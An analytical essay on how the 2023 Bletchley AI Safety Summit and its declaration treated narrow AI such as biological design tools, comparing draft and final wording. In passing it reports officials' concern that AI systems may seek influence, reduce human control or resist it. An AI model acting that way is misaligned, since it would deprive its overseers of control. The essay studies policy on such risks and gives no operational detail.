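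GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) develops the same five scenarios and scores each from 1 to 5 on several factors. The workforce scenario gets 5 for safety, the highest score. GO-Science concluded that policymakers would need to consider highly capable narrow AI when managing risks, but its example was widespread automation, one of the problems the summit had left to others. The summit's participants could not have read this report. It is dated January 2024, and the UK government added it to the discussion paper's web page as Annex C only in April 2025.

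The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws partly on intelligence assessments. Generative AI creates new content. RFdiffusion fits that description because it creates new proteins, but the annex is about text, images, audio and video. The government warned that people could use generative AI to "assemble knowledge" for physical attacks, including biological ones, but did not mention design tools. It expected digital threats such as cybercrime and fraud to be more likely and more damaging up to 2025.

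### The roundtables

The UK government published the summit's programme on 16 October. The first day had eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. The titles of the risk sessions all referred to frontier AI:

1. Risks to Global Safety from Frontier AI Misuse
2. Risks from Unpredictable Advances in Frontier AI Capability
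3. Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI
4. Risks from the Integration of Frontier AI into Society

The description of the session on misuse limits the topic to "recent and next generation frontier AI models". The session would otherwise have been the natural place to discuss biological design tools, because the description mentions biosecurity.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises all eight discussions in points that the government reviewed with the chairs. None of the summaries mentions narrow AI.

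François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. Its summary states that GPT-4 and similar models make it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including cyber attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. Participants expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and more widely available, and wanted governments to add to the safeguards companies had started to build. The UK government's discussion paper had distinguished, in its discussion of biology, between general models, which mainly supply knowledge and instructions, and specialised tools, which help with design. The roundtable summary attributes help with design to the general models and does not mention the specialised tools.

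Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the discussion of unpredictable advances. Participants thought that growing investment would continue to produce abilities that developers had neither predicted nor intended, and that the promise of benefits was no reason to rush safety testing. They also worried about open models, because nobody can withdraw one after its release, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The same worry applies well to biological design tools, which developers often release openly, but the participants probably had general models in mind. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, the scepticism about open models was almost entirely about Llama 2, Meta's open language model.

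In the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, participants considered the AI of the time fairly easy to control because it needed human prompts, usually failed at long-term planning and had little ability to act in the world. Much of this is now out of date, since NTI describes coding agents that need very little human intervention. Participants expected AI to improve in these areas and could not rule out that future frontier AI might pose an existential threat. They discussed tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause.

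The participants also agreed that people should not hand some decisions to AI, and that society needs to avoid relying on it too much. Although they were discussing frontier AI, both points also apply to narrow AI. For example, a rule against letting AI make a certain medical decision would apply equally to a specialised program and a chatbot.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on society, which covered threats to democracy, human rights and equality. Participants wanted evaluations of AI models to take account of where people use the models, but the summary contains nothing about specialised systems.

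The sessions were closed, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported, and the summaries are only a few points long, so somebody may well have mentioned biological tools without the summaries recording it. Scientists also had a chance to raise them beforehand. The Royal Society (2023) held an official event with ministers, scientists and technology experts in the week before the summit, and wrote that it fed into the discussions at Bletchley. The UK government's summary of views from all the preparatory events includes several risks that were not exclusive to frontier AI, among them autonomous weapons, but no concern about biological design tools. This evidence suggests that narrow AI was never a prominent subject, though it does not show that nobody discussed it.

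CSIS described the summit's scope as the safety of foundation models at the research frontier, which leaves out the narrow-AI clause but fairly describes the roundtables. The same commentary shows that the United States had already connected misuse with specialised models. Days before the summit, it announced an executive order that required developers to report certain AI models and set a lower computing-power threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for any other kind.

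### The chair's summary

The UK government, as chair, closed the summit with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). According to the summary, participants regarded misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Leaps in capability were not one of the introduction paper's two categories of risk. Adding them moved the emphasis further towards general models, since the worry was that developers would scale up a broad model and get abilities they had not expected.

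The main practical agreement was also about frontier AI. Several governments and the companies that develop frontier models agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before release. The plan did not cover, for example, a university laboratory with a new protein-design tool.

One proposal in the chair's summary would cover both narrow and general systems. In a discussion of risks that depend on where people use AI, someone suggested that "any AI used in critical infrastructure" should have an infallible off-switch. That would include a narrow program that balances supply and demand on a power grid. The proposal was one of several ideas that participants put off until later meetings.

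The table below matches the two kinds of system with the two risks. "Stated" means the government or the participants made the connection explicitly, and "implied" means it follows from their examples.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Stated in the discussion paper, the annexes and the roundtable on misuse | Stated in the discussion paper, Annex A and the roundtable on loss of control |
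| Narrow AI | Stated for biological design tools in the discussion paper; implied for voice imitation and some malware; absent from the roundtable summaries | Implied for gradual dependence, by the recommendation and medical algorithms; absent for systems that actively resist control |

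## How the clause changed between the October draft and the declaration

The published accounts of the roundtables barely mention narrow AI, but the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, includes it. The UK put it in an early draft, and the declaration kept it in different words. The edits are small, but they affect how many narrow systems the clause covers and which of the declaration's commitments apply to them.

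Public knowledge of the draft comes from one news report, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). It quotes from a draft communiqué (a joint government statement) dated 16 October, which attendees had received and the news agency Bloomberg had seen. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed many of the same sentences but took them from Bloomberg, so it is not independent confirmation.

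Milligan and Deutsch published only extracts from the October draft, so a phrase that appears only in the declaration may also have been in the draft. However, they quoted the whole sentence on narrow AI. The UK government last updated its web page of the declaration in February 2025, but a copy dated 1 November 2023 has the same clause.

### The negotiating timeline

The main dates are:

- **16 October:** The draft communiqué bears this date.
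- **19 October:** Milligan and Deutsch reported on the draft. According to a separate document, officials wanted to settle the wording by 25 October. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that the UK was close to a final version, although the text could still change.
- **25 October:** The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, registered a document with "Final version of the communiqué" in its title.
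- **27 October:** The Council asked the member states to endorse the text on the EU's behalf.
- **30 October:** They all voted in favour.
- **1 November:** The UK published the declaration on the first day of the summit.

Officials therefore seem to have met their target, in which case the clause reached its final form within nine days of the draft. The Council restricted access to the 25 October document, listed in its register as *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (Council of the EU, 2023), so outsiders cannot simply compare it with the declaration. But the two probably match in substance, because the Council's notice of the result identifies the text by that document's number, and the UK published the declaration two days later. If the text had changed significantly in between, the European Commission, which handled the matter for the EU, would have had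 approval for a different text.

Minor edits were still possible. Before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) proposed that the texts could still change as long as this did not affect the substance of the EU's positions. The 2023 question to member states has no such condition.

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak promised to "push hard to agree on the first ever international statement" about AI's risks, according to WebJosh's *Rishi Sunak calls for joint global stand on AI safety*. This is only weak evidence that the wording was still open, because the EU had not yet voted and other governments may not have approved the statement either. Sunak would still have needed their agreement even if nobody was changing the text.

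The EU's procedure left its member states little room to change the communiqué after 25 October. The Council can decide separately whether to negotiate a non-binding instrument and whether to sign it. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2023) includes both kinds of decision from the same week: permission to negotiate pledges on renewable energy and permission to sign a declaration on Earth observation. For the AI communiqué, the Council combined the two decisions. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) asked governments to approve the negotiations and endorse the result with a single yes or no by 17.00 Brussels time on 30 October. Governments could add statements, but the form gave them no way to propose different wording.

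The committee of national representatives that prepares the Council's work had agreed to this vote without discussion on 27 October. The same day, it heard a report on the latest negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's AI law.

Individual EU governments may have influenced the wording earlier, as they did before the Seoul summit. They discussed drafts of the Seoul texts in a working party and sent written comments, and the final versions reflected their feedback. The title of the Council's document of 25 October mentions coordinating the member states' positions, but the summary record contains no details.

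Ministers did not write the clause at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced on 1 November that countries had reached the agreement there that day. They formally committed to it then, but the text had probably been settled beforehand. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the word "summit" may have been a mistake. He said it can suggest exhausted leaders arguing over text until four in the morning, and Bletchley "was never going to do that".

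### What changed in the wording

The table compares the passages for which both versions are public.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Place of narrow AI | Risks arise at the "'frontier' of general-purpose AI" and also "in some cases specific narrow AI" | The "'frontier' of AI" means highly capable general-purpose models and also "relevant specific narrow AI" |
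| Test for a narrow system | It "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | It "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Weight of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
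| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| Developers with a particularly strong responsibility | Those with "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | Those "developing frontier AI capabilities", in particular systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
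| What developers and others should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| Evaluation metrics | "clear" | "appropriate" |
| Safe and responsible design of all AI | AI "must be" designed this way | AI "should be" designed this way |

The first change had the largest effect. In the draft, particular safety risks came from both the frontier of general-purpose AI and some narrow systems outside it. The UK had taken this wording almost word for word from its September scope statement. In the declaration, governments instead defined the frontier of AI to include some narrow systems.

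If a university laboratory trained a specialised model that could design more virulent viruses, the model would be a source of risk but not frontier AI under the October draft's terms. Under the declaration's terms, it could be both.

This matters because most of the declaration's practical content is about frontier AI. After defining the frontier, the governments used the term "frontier AI" seven more times, to say which developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which private companies should be more transparent, what a new research network should study and which risks future summits should address. If the draft was similar, it included narrow AI in its description of the problem but not in most of its remedies. At least the draft's sentence about developers was limited to "frontier AI capabilities".

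The sentence on special responsibility also changed. The draft assigned that responsibility to developers whose frontier capabilities were unusually powerful and potentially dangerous. The declaration assigns it to anyone developing frontier AI capabilities, particularly for unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems. Together, the two edits arguably give the university laboratory a special responsibility, which it did not have under the draft because its model was not frontier AI. The responsibility is not legally enforceable.

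The wording of the test for narrow systems also became broader. A dangerous capability has to threaten severe harm, but "harm" alone sets no minimum severity. A program that discriminates against women when screening job applications could therefore meet the declaration's test, even though the UK had left bias to other forums in September. A navigation app that sends drivers down unsuitable roads might qualify too.

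Governments probably did not mean to include such programs. The sentence comes in a paragraph about misuse, control and catastrophic harm, while the paragraph before it deals with bias, privacy and fairness. The word "relevant" also restricts the clause, as "in some cases" did in the draft, but the declaration gives no way to identify the relevant systems. Its comparison with "today's most advanced models" may exclude many narrow systems again, depending on how one reads the sentence.

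The new wording on loss of control is milder but, less obviously, covers more. The UK's draft described AI systems that seek influence and reduce human control, which fits a capable general agent but not a protein-design tool. The declaration refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". For example, a recommendation algorithm that promotes extremist videos because they keep people watching is not aligned with what its users or most of its developers want. It does not seek influence, and its owner can switch it off, but it could still count as an issue of control under the declaration, though not under the draft.

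The softer language made it easier to connect narrow AI with loss of control, which had been the weakest connection in the UK's own documents. However, the declaration no longer describes the more alarming scenario. Readers worried about that scenario could still recognise the subject. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended this paragraph in particular to people concerned about existential risk from AI.

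The draft attributed these issues to people not fully understanding the capabilities involved, and the governments also added in the declaration that the capabilities "are therefore hard to predict". Like the UK's September argument about unpredictability, this explanation fits general-purpose models much better than narrow ones, although the wider definition covers both.

The October draft described misuse and problems of control as the sources of the most significant risks from frontier models and dangerous narrow systems, whereas the declaration says only that they "may" create substantial risks. Because the governments stopped ranking the risks, a narrow system that causes serious harm in some other way, such as by failing in a hospital, fits slightly more easily within the declaration's wording.

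Most of the remaining edits have little effect on the clause. The draft's "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous" capabilities became "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant" ones. "Most significant" is less informative, because a significant capability need not be hazardous. But in the declaration, "these AI models" follows the new definition of the frontier, so the warning about catastrophic harm can also apply to narrow AI.

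The declaration kept the October draft's concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Biotechnology matters more for narrow AI, because the UK's only example of a dangerous narrow system was a model for bioengineering. The declaration omits that example. The governments wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks in such domains, but did not say whether a chatbot or a design tool was more likely to cause them.

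### What the negotiators are known to have wanted

No published account identifies who changed the clause or why. There is some evidence of what the main participants wanted from the summit, but none of it concerns narrow AI.

According to Milligan and Deutsch, the UK wanted countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" and to express particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does both. The UK also planned follow-up meetings every six months and proposed that a panel of academics, nominated by the participating countries, write an annual report on the state of AI safety science. The declaration includes neither, only a plan to meet again in 2024 and support for a network of researchers. Milligan and Deutsch learned of the panel from an accompanying document and of the meetings from an unnamed source, so the draft itself may not have contained either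 plan, and their absence from the declaration is not necessarily a defeat for the UK.

Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Commission was pushing for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, which was already one of the UK's objectives. The Commission also wanted any agreed approach to be consistent with the EU's AI legislation, including a focus on misuse in cyber attacks and on loss of control. The declaration partly meets this second aim because it allows countries to classify risks according to their "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", as the EU was about to do in the AI Act. But that passage may already have been in the draft, and it does not affect which narrow systems the clause covers.

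During a visit to Washington in June, Sunak sought President Biden's backing to host the summit. An American official later said that the administration had worked very closely with the UK on it, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). This gave the US plenty of opportunity to comment on drafts, but the official did not say whether it had asked for any changes. The official was also trying to play down reports of tension between the two governments, and so had a reason to stress their cooperation.

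China's known positions relate less directly to the clause. At the opening session, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. An analyst quoted in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) took the second remark as an allusion to American restrictions on chip exports, which the US had tightened on 17 October, the day after the date on the draft. A government in China's position might well resist calling AI capabilities "dangerous", since the label could help to justify restrictions on access, but this is speculation, and other countries that hoped to benefit from AI had similar reasons.

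### Two likely explanations

The wording is better evidence of why the clause changed than the negotiators' public positions. The word "dangerous" appears four times in the published extracts from the draft and never in the declaration. Three instances became some form of "harm", and the fourth became "significant". Replacing every instance suggests that somebody objected to the word wherever it appeared, and that the broader test for narrow AI was a side effect. In passages unrelated to narrow AI, "must" became "should" and "clear" became "appropriate", which also suggests general softening.

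The UK kept using the stronger language itself. Its discussion paper, published on 25 October, still had the box for "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" and included a chapter on AI systems that might actively seek influence. A day later, Sunak described a complete loss of control over AI as an "unlikely but extreme" scenario. Since the UK evidently still believed what the draft said, it probably softened the joint text to get other countries to agree. They may have asked for the change, or the UK may have expected them to.

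Moving narrow AI into the definition of frontier AI made the clause stronger, so this change needs a different explanation. Almost every phrase in the declaration's sentence comes from the UK's September paper, which had the narrow-AI clause in one sentence and the definition of frontier AI in another. Most likely, a drafter merged the two to save space, which would explain why narrow AI appears in the middle of a definition of a different kind of AI.

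The UK also had a reason to want a definition in the text. In September it had promised to discuss the meaning of frontier AI with attendees, and as chair it later presented the declaration as an initial shared understanding of the term.

Alternatively, a delegation may have asked for narrow AI to count as frontier AI. This would have suited the EU, since the AI Act regulates many specialised systems according to their use. But a delegation that wanted to strengthen the clause would have had little reason to accept the vague word "relevant", and would probably have asked for examples.

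## What the declaration's sentence on narrow AI covers

The declaration's only mention of narrow AI is a phrase in the middle of a long sentence. In the final text, which the UK government published on 1 November, the sentence runs as follows:

1. It opens by placing "particular safety risks" at the "'frontier' of AI".
2. It defines the frontier as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", that could do many kinds of work.
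3. Between dashes, it adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".
4. It ends with the words "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

It isn't clear whether the closing words apply to narrow AI. This matters because the words between the dashes hardly limit which narrow AI the sentence covers.

### "Relevant", "specific" and "could exhibit"

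The declaration has no glossary, so the governments did not formally agree on what "narrow AI" means. They presumably meant specialised systems, as the UK did in its glossaries.

The word "relevant" limits which narrow systems the clause covers, but it is unclear what they must be relevant to. The most natural answer is the risks in the next sentence, misuse and problems of control. A model that helps to design pathogens would then be relevant, and a program that recommends films probably would not. "Relevant" could also mean relevant to general-purpose AI, for example because a chatbot could use the narrow system as a tool. This reading would fit one of the UK's reasons for including narrow AI in September, but it would leave out a hazardous program that only human specialists can operate.

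It is also possible that nobody gave the word "relevant" much thought. The declaration uses it nine times, five of them in the phrase "other relevant initiatives", and never gives a standard for deciding what is relevant. A word like this helps governments agree on a text while each keeps its own view of what the text includes.

"Specific" probably means "particular", though it could mean "specialised", which would repeat "narrow". The governments used the word only one other time, in "the specific risks most likely found in relation to frontier AI", where it can only mean "particular". The clause would then cover certain systems, not a whole class of them. If one protein-design model could produce toxins, that would not put every protein-design model at the frontier. Someone would have to assess each model, or at least each type, and the declaration does not give anyone this job.

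"Could exhibit" means that a system can qualify before it has done anything harmful. There are several ways in which this might be true of a narrow system:

- It already has a harmful capability that nobody has tested for.
- It would gain one after a small change. The drug-discovery system that researchers turned towards toxicity "could exhibit" a harmful capability even before they changed its goal.
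- A later version might have one.

The last of these is too broad a reading, since almost any program in biology or chemistry might have a dangerous successor. A sensible limit is to consider only what the existing system could do, perhaps after changes a competent user could make.

The governments were just as forward-looking about general models. In September, the UK government had described these as models that "can perform" a wide variety of tasks. In the declaration, the governments wrote "could perform", which suits a document about models that companies have not built yet.

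The test for narrow systems is very easy to pass because "harm" has no minimum severity either. Most software could exhibit a capability that causes someone some harm. The only meaningful limits on the clause are the word "relevant", which is vague, and the closing words, if they apply.

### Three readings of the closing words

The ambiguity comes from a small change in grammar. In its September definition, the UK wrote that general-purpose models can perform many tasks "and match or exceed" the capabilities of the best models. Narrow AI was in a different sentence, so the comparison could not apply to it. In the declaration, "and" became "which". If the drafters had kept "and", the words after the second dash would clearly have continued the description of general-purpose models. "Which" can refer either to those models or to everything before it in the definition.

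There are three main ways to read the result:

- On the **general-only reading**, the closing words apply only to general-purpose models. A narrow system is at the frontier if it is relevant and could exhibit harmful capabilities, regardless of how advanced it is.
- On the **best-general-model reading**, the closing words apply to narrow systems too, and "today's most advanced models" are the leading general ones. In 2023, according to the UK government, these were mainly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A narrow system has to match them.
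- On the **best-in-field reading**, the closing words apply to narrow systems, but one compares each system with others of its kind. A protein-design model has to be potentially harmful and at least as good as the best protein-design models.

The best-general-model reading also leaves unclear what a narrow system would have to match. If it had to match all of GPT-4's capabilities, no narrow system could qualify, because a program that could do everything GPT-4 does would not be narrow. If it only had to do its own job as well as GPT-4 does, nearly every useful narrow system would qualify, because a specialised program is of little use if a chatbot does its job better.

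The closing words also cannot describe narrow AI alone, because "match" is a plural verb and "narrow AI" is singular. They could describe general-purpose models alone or both kinds of system. They could also describe "capabilities", the nearest plural noun. A narrow system would then qualify if its harmful capabilities at least equalled those of the best models, which is close to comparing it with GPT-4 at a single job. But the drafters are unlikely to have meant this, because the second dash separates "capabilities that cause harm" from "which".

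A translation might help, especially into a language such as Japanese, which puts this kind of description before the noun, because the translator would have to decide which noun it belongs to. There seems to be no official translation that settles the matter. The Austrian parliament's register lists the EU's final version, which the Council of the EU circulated on 25 October, as an English document. Even an official translation would mainly show how one government's translators understood the English.

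### Four systems under each reading

Applying each reading to some examples is the easiest way to see how much the choice of reading matters. Suppose it is November 2023 and "harm" means serious harm of the kind the UK was worried about.

A top chess engine is far better at chess than any person or chatbot, but its worst likely misuse is cheating in a tournament, which is not a safety risk. It is therefore outside the frontier on all three readings. On the best-in-field reading, it easily passes the comparison with other systems and is excluded only because it is harmless.

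A protein-structure predictor, such as AlphaFold, is harder to classify. It predicts a protein's shape but does not design new proteins. The UK named AlphaFold2 in its discussion paper as one of the tools that people might combine with frontier AI to engineer biological agents. It is debatable whether predicting a shape is itself a "capability that causes harm", because it would be only one step in a long process. The predictor is borderline on the general-only reading. It is excluded on the best-general-model reading if one compares overall capabilities. On the best-in-field reading, a leading predictor is borderline and an outdated one is excluded.

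The readings differ most on the drug-design model that researchers redirected to seek toxic molecules. If the comparison with today's most advanced models applies only to general-purpose AI, the sentence covers the drug-design model without any comparison. The model is excluded if narrow AI must also match the best general-purpose model, because it can't translate a sentence or write code.

On the best-in-field reading, whether the declaration covers this model depends on how its field is defined. If the field is drug design, other companies may well have better models, which would exclude this one, but it has few competitors in designing toxic molecules and would probably be covered if that were the field. The declaration contains no guidance on which definition to use.

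The sentence does not cover an older general chatbot, such as one based on GPT-3.5, on any of the three readings, because all of them apply the closing words to general-purpose models. GPT-3.5 was clearly behind the most advanced models by then. For example, the UK government reported that it scored below most humans on calculus questions, whereas GPT-4 scored around the human median. The chatbot also does not qualify as narrow AI, because it does many kinds of work. It would be excluded even if it gave dangerous advice more readily than its successor.

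The table adds the September diagram for comparison. The column for the best-general-model reading assumes that one compares overall capabilities.

| System | General-only | Best general model | Best in field | September diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Out | Out | Out | Out (low-risk narrow system) |
| Protein-structure predictor | Borderline | Out | Borderline if it is a leading predictor, otherwise out | Borderline |
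| Drug-design model turned towards toxicity | In | Out | Depends on how one defines the field | In (narrow AI with dangerous capabilities) |
| Older general chatbot | Out | Out | Out | Out (sub-frontier foundation model) |

If narrow systems are compared with GPT-4 only at their own tasks, the best-general-model column becomes the same as the general-only column. AlphaFold was better than GPT-4 at predicting protein structures, and the drug-design model was presumably better at finding toxic molecules. But if general models overtook a narrow system at its task, it would no longer count as frontier AI, even though it would be just as harmful as before.

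### Which reading fits best

The general-only reading fits best. It gives the same result as the September diagram for all four systems, because the diagram also sorts narrow systems only by how dangerous they are. It also makes the best sense of the dashes. Without the words between them, the declaration's sentence is very close to the UK's September definition of frontier AI.

The least plausible reading is that narrow AI must be compared with the best general-purpose models. Under that reading, either no narrow system qualifies or the comparison is so easy to meet that it hardly matters. It would be strange for governments to add a type of system to a definition and then set a condition that no such system could meet, though they do sometimes agree on empty phrases.

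The best-in-field reading has more in its favor. It keeps the normal meaning of "frontier", the leading edge of a technology, and it would be odd to describe a mediocre old program for finding toxins that way. It also adds a second condition to the harm test, which is much too easy to pass on its own. On the general-only reading, slightly harmful programs are excluded only by the vague word "relevant".

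The best-in-field reading depends on words such as "in their own field" that are not in the sentence. It also fits badly with the purpose of including narrow AI. When a better toxin-finding model comes out, the old one is no longer at the frontier, but anyone who has a copy can still use it to find the same molecules. Older general-purpose models also drop out of the frontier this way, but their rank is at least a rough substitute for tests that nobody can complete. If a narrow system is already known to be able to design chemical weapons, its rank adds very little.

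The UK's own statements slightly favour the general-only reading, because its formal definition of frontier AI covered only general-purpose models. The government's press release of 1 November described frontier AI as "systems where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks", which could include a hazardous narrow system whether or not it was the best of its kind, but this was a phrase for journalists. *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the formal definition and the declaration's sentence close together without remarking on the difference.

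In its summary as chair, the UK government called the declaration's understanding of frontier AI "initial", which suggests that it expected governments to refine the definition later. One practical reason to do so is that the sentence refers to "today's" most advanced models without giving a date. New Zealand joined in October 2024 with the wording unchanged, so it is unclear whether it accepted a comparison with the models of 2023 or those of 2024. This ambiguity affects general models, and it also affects narrow ones if the sentence compares them with the best models in their field.

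### What the declaration asks of developers

The definition matters mainly because the governments placed additional expectations on developers of frontier AI. The declaration's first paragraph states that all AI should be safe, trustworthy and responsible, which applies to a chess engine as much as to GPT-4. The definition affects whether any of the additional expectations also apply to makers of narrow systems.

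The paragraph that defines the frontier also warns of catastrophic harm from the capabilities of "these AI models", which probably include narrow AI as well as general-purpose models. A program that designs proteins is a model in any ordinary sense, and the governments had just named biotechnology as one of the fields that especially concerned them. One could argue that the phrase covers only the general-purpose models, because the governments wrote about general-purpose "models" and narrow "AI", but this difference in wording is probably accidental.

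Three paragraphs later, in its main passage on developers, the declaration says that those "developing frontier AI capabilities" have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". On the general-only reading, this responsibility extends to makers of relevant narrow systems that could cause harm. On the best-in-field reading, it extends to them only if their systems are also among the best of their kind. On the best-general-model reading, it probably doesn't extend to anyone who makes only narrow systems.

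The governments added that this responsibility applied "in particular" to systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Any narrow system at the frontier is potentially harmful by definition, but "unusually powerful" again raises the problem of comparison, because the toxic drug-design model is powerful at one job and useless for everything else. The developer of a less powerful frontier system still has a particularly strong responsibility, since "in particular" adds emphasis and does not set a further condition.

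The declaration covers transparency in two places, for different groups. In the first, the governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". They did not mention the frontier here, so the makers of hazardous narrow systems are included on any reading of the definition, as long as they count as "relevant". But the governments only encouraged this openness and asked for it to be "context-appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of freedom.

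The second passage is part of the governments' agenda for their own policies, which includes "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". Its scope depends on how the frontier is defined, and it covers only private actors, which excludes public universities. If a company sells a narrow model for protein design and a public university gives away a similar one, the passage can apply only to the company, although many more people may be able to misuse the university's model. The university would still come under the wider appeal to all relevant actors, and the governments said elsewhere that academia has a role in AI safety.

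None of this obliges developers to do anything. Governments, not companies or universities, endorsed the declaration. When they "affirm" that developers have a responsibility, they are saying what they think others should do. They used the firmer word "resolve" for their own plans to cooperate, but those plans aren't legally binding either. The clause could still have some influence, for example if a funder or a national regulator used it to justify asking for safety tests.

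### Deciding without a threshold or a test

A developer trying to follow the declaration would also struggle to tell whether it applied. Suppose a university laboratory is about to release a protein-design model. If the model is at the frontier, the laboratory should test it for harmful capabilities. But the model is at the frontier only if it could exhibit such capabilities, which the laboratory would find out by testing.

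The word "could" partly solves this, because the laboratory needs to know only that its model might realistically be dangerous, not that it is. A short initial assessment may be enough to decide whether fuller tests are worthwhile. The laboratory could reasonably stop there if the model designs enzymes for washing powder and was not trained on any data about toxins or viruses, but it should probably go further if the model was trained on viral proteins.

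The declaration does not list the capabilities to test for, set a level at which they become serious, or name a body that could answer questions. It also has no threshold for computing power. Such thresholds are crude, but a developer can at least tell whether a model exceeds them. The American executive order announced that week set such a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

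The governments left these decisions to individual countries and accepted that approaches might differ. One country could require tests for protein-design models while another did not, and both would be consistent with the declaration. This flexibility is defensible because officials from so many governments could hardly have agreed on a good list of dangerous biological capabilities in the weeks before the summit, and any list might soon have been out of date. But the clause has an effect only if someone later decides which systems it covers.

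The first practical step on testing came the next day and mainly concerned developers of general-purpose models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on a session held on 2 November, lists ten countries and the EU as participants, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The countries and the EU make up 11 of the declaration's 29 original signatories, and China is not among the 11. At least one of the companies, Google DeepMind, had developed a well-known narrow system, AlphaFold, but the list includes no university laboratories or specialist biotechnology companies.

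## AI models for bioengineering, the government's one example

The declaration doesn't mention any specific narrow system, and the UK government's September diagram listed only one type of hazardous narrow AI, "AI models for bioengineering". In 2023 this example was more a forecast than a description, because although biologists were already using such models, the best-known demonstration of a dangerous narrow system came from chemistry. As of 2026, the example fits a few real tools quite well, although general-purpose models can now run some of them for a user.

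### How a design tool differs from a language model

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" a few months before the summit. The term covers systems that learn from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents.

A large language model learns mainly from text, including scientific papers and discussion forums, and answers a question about a protein in sentences, perhaps with some code. A design tool learns from biological records, such as DNA or the sequences and shapes of known proteins. It produces more biological data, which may be a string of letters that stands for a new protein, a predicted shape, or a score for how much a mutation would change a protein's behaviour. Most people could do nothing with this output, but a biologist with a laboratory can have the new protein made and test it.

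Advanced biological tools also take more skill to use than chatbots, which anyone who can write can use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users of these tools often have to choose the right one, run it with typed commands, prepare the input correctly, write their own scripts and interpret technical output. Many jobs need several tools, which the user has to connect. In 2023 these demands limited the tools mostly to people who knew both biology and computing.

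### The evidence available in 2023

The drug-discovery case that Anderljung and colleagues cited comes from a 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues. The researchers took a model that normally avoided toxic molecules and reversed that goal. The model produced a list of toxic candidates within hours, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

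The study was better evidence about narrow systems in general than about the government's example, because the model designed small molecules, which is chemistry, not bioengineering. Sandbrink thought biological agents could be more dangerous than chemical ones because some spread from person to person, but he had only an argument about biology and no comparable experiment.

The argument was that the two kinds of AI increase the risk in different ways. Language models could help more people do what only a few experts can do now, by explaining existing knowledge that those people would otherwise struggle to find or understand. Design tools could increase the maximum possible harm by letting experts make things that nobody can make today. Sandbrink was most worried about the combination, which could put those more harmful things within reach of more people.

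He thought design tools might eventually help someone make pathogens more dangerous than natural ones. Some researchers think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly, which these tools might help overcome. He also thought states might find biological weapons more attractive if AI made their effects more predictable.

Sandbrink described most of these risks as speculative. His examples of design tools were RFdiffusion, ProGen2 and Ankh, all of which had open-source releases. He thought such tools were limited to simple proteins, as the government later noted in its discussion paper. He considered an attack with an AI-designed pathogen unlikely, because very few people would want to carry one out and it would take a lot of skill, time and money.

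None of the three tools had a demonstrated dangerous capability like the one Urbina and colleagues had found in chemistry. They fitted the upper left box of the diagram only because of what they or their successors might do. This is consistent with the government's phrase "potentially dangerous capabilities", but its one example was based on an expectation of how the field would develop.

The example also did not fit well with the government's focus on misuse by non-state actors. Sandbrink argued that most such actors would gain mainly from language models, while sophisticated groups and states were best placed to exploit design tools.

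### Laboratory work as a barrier

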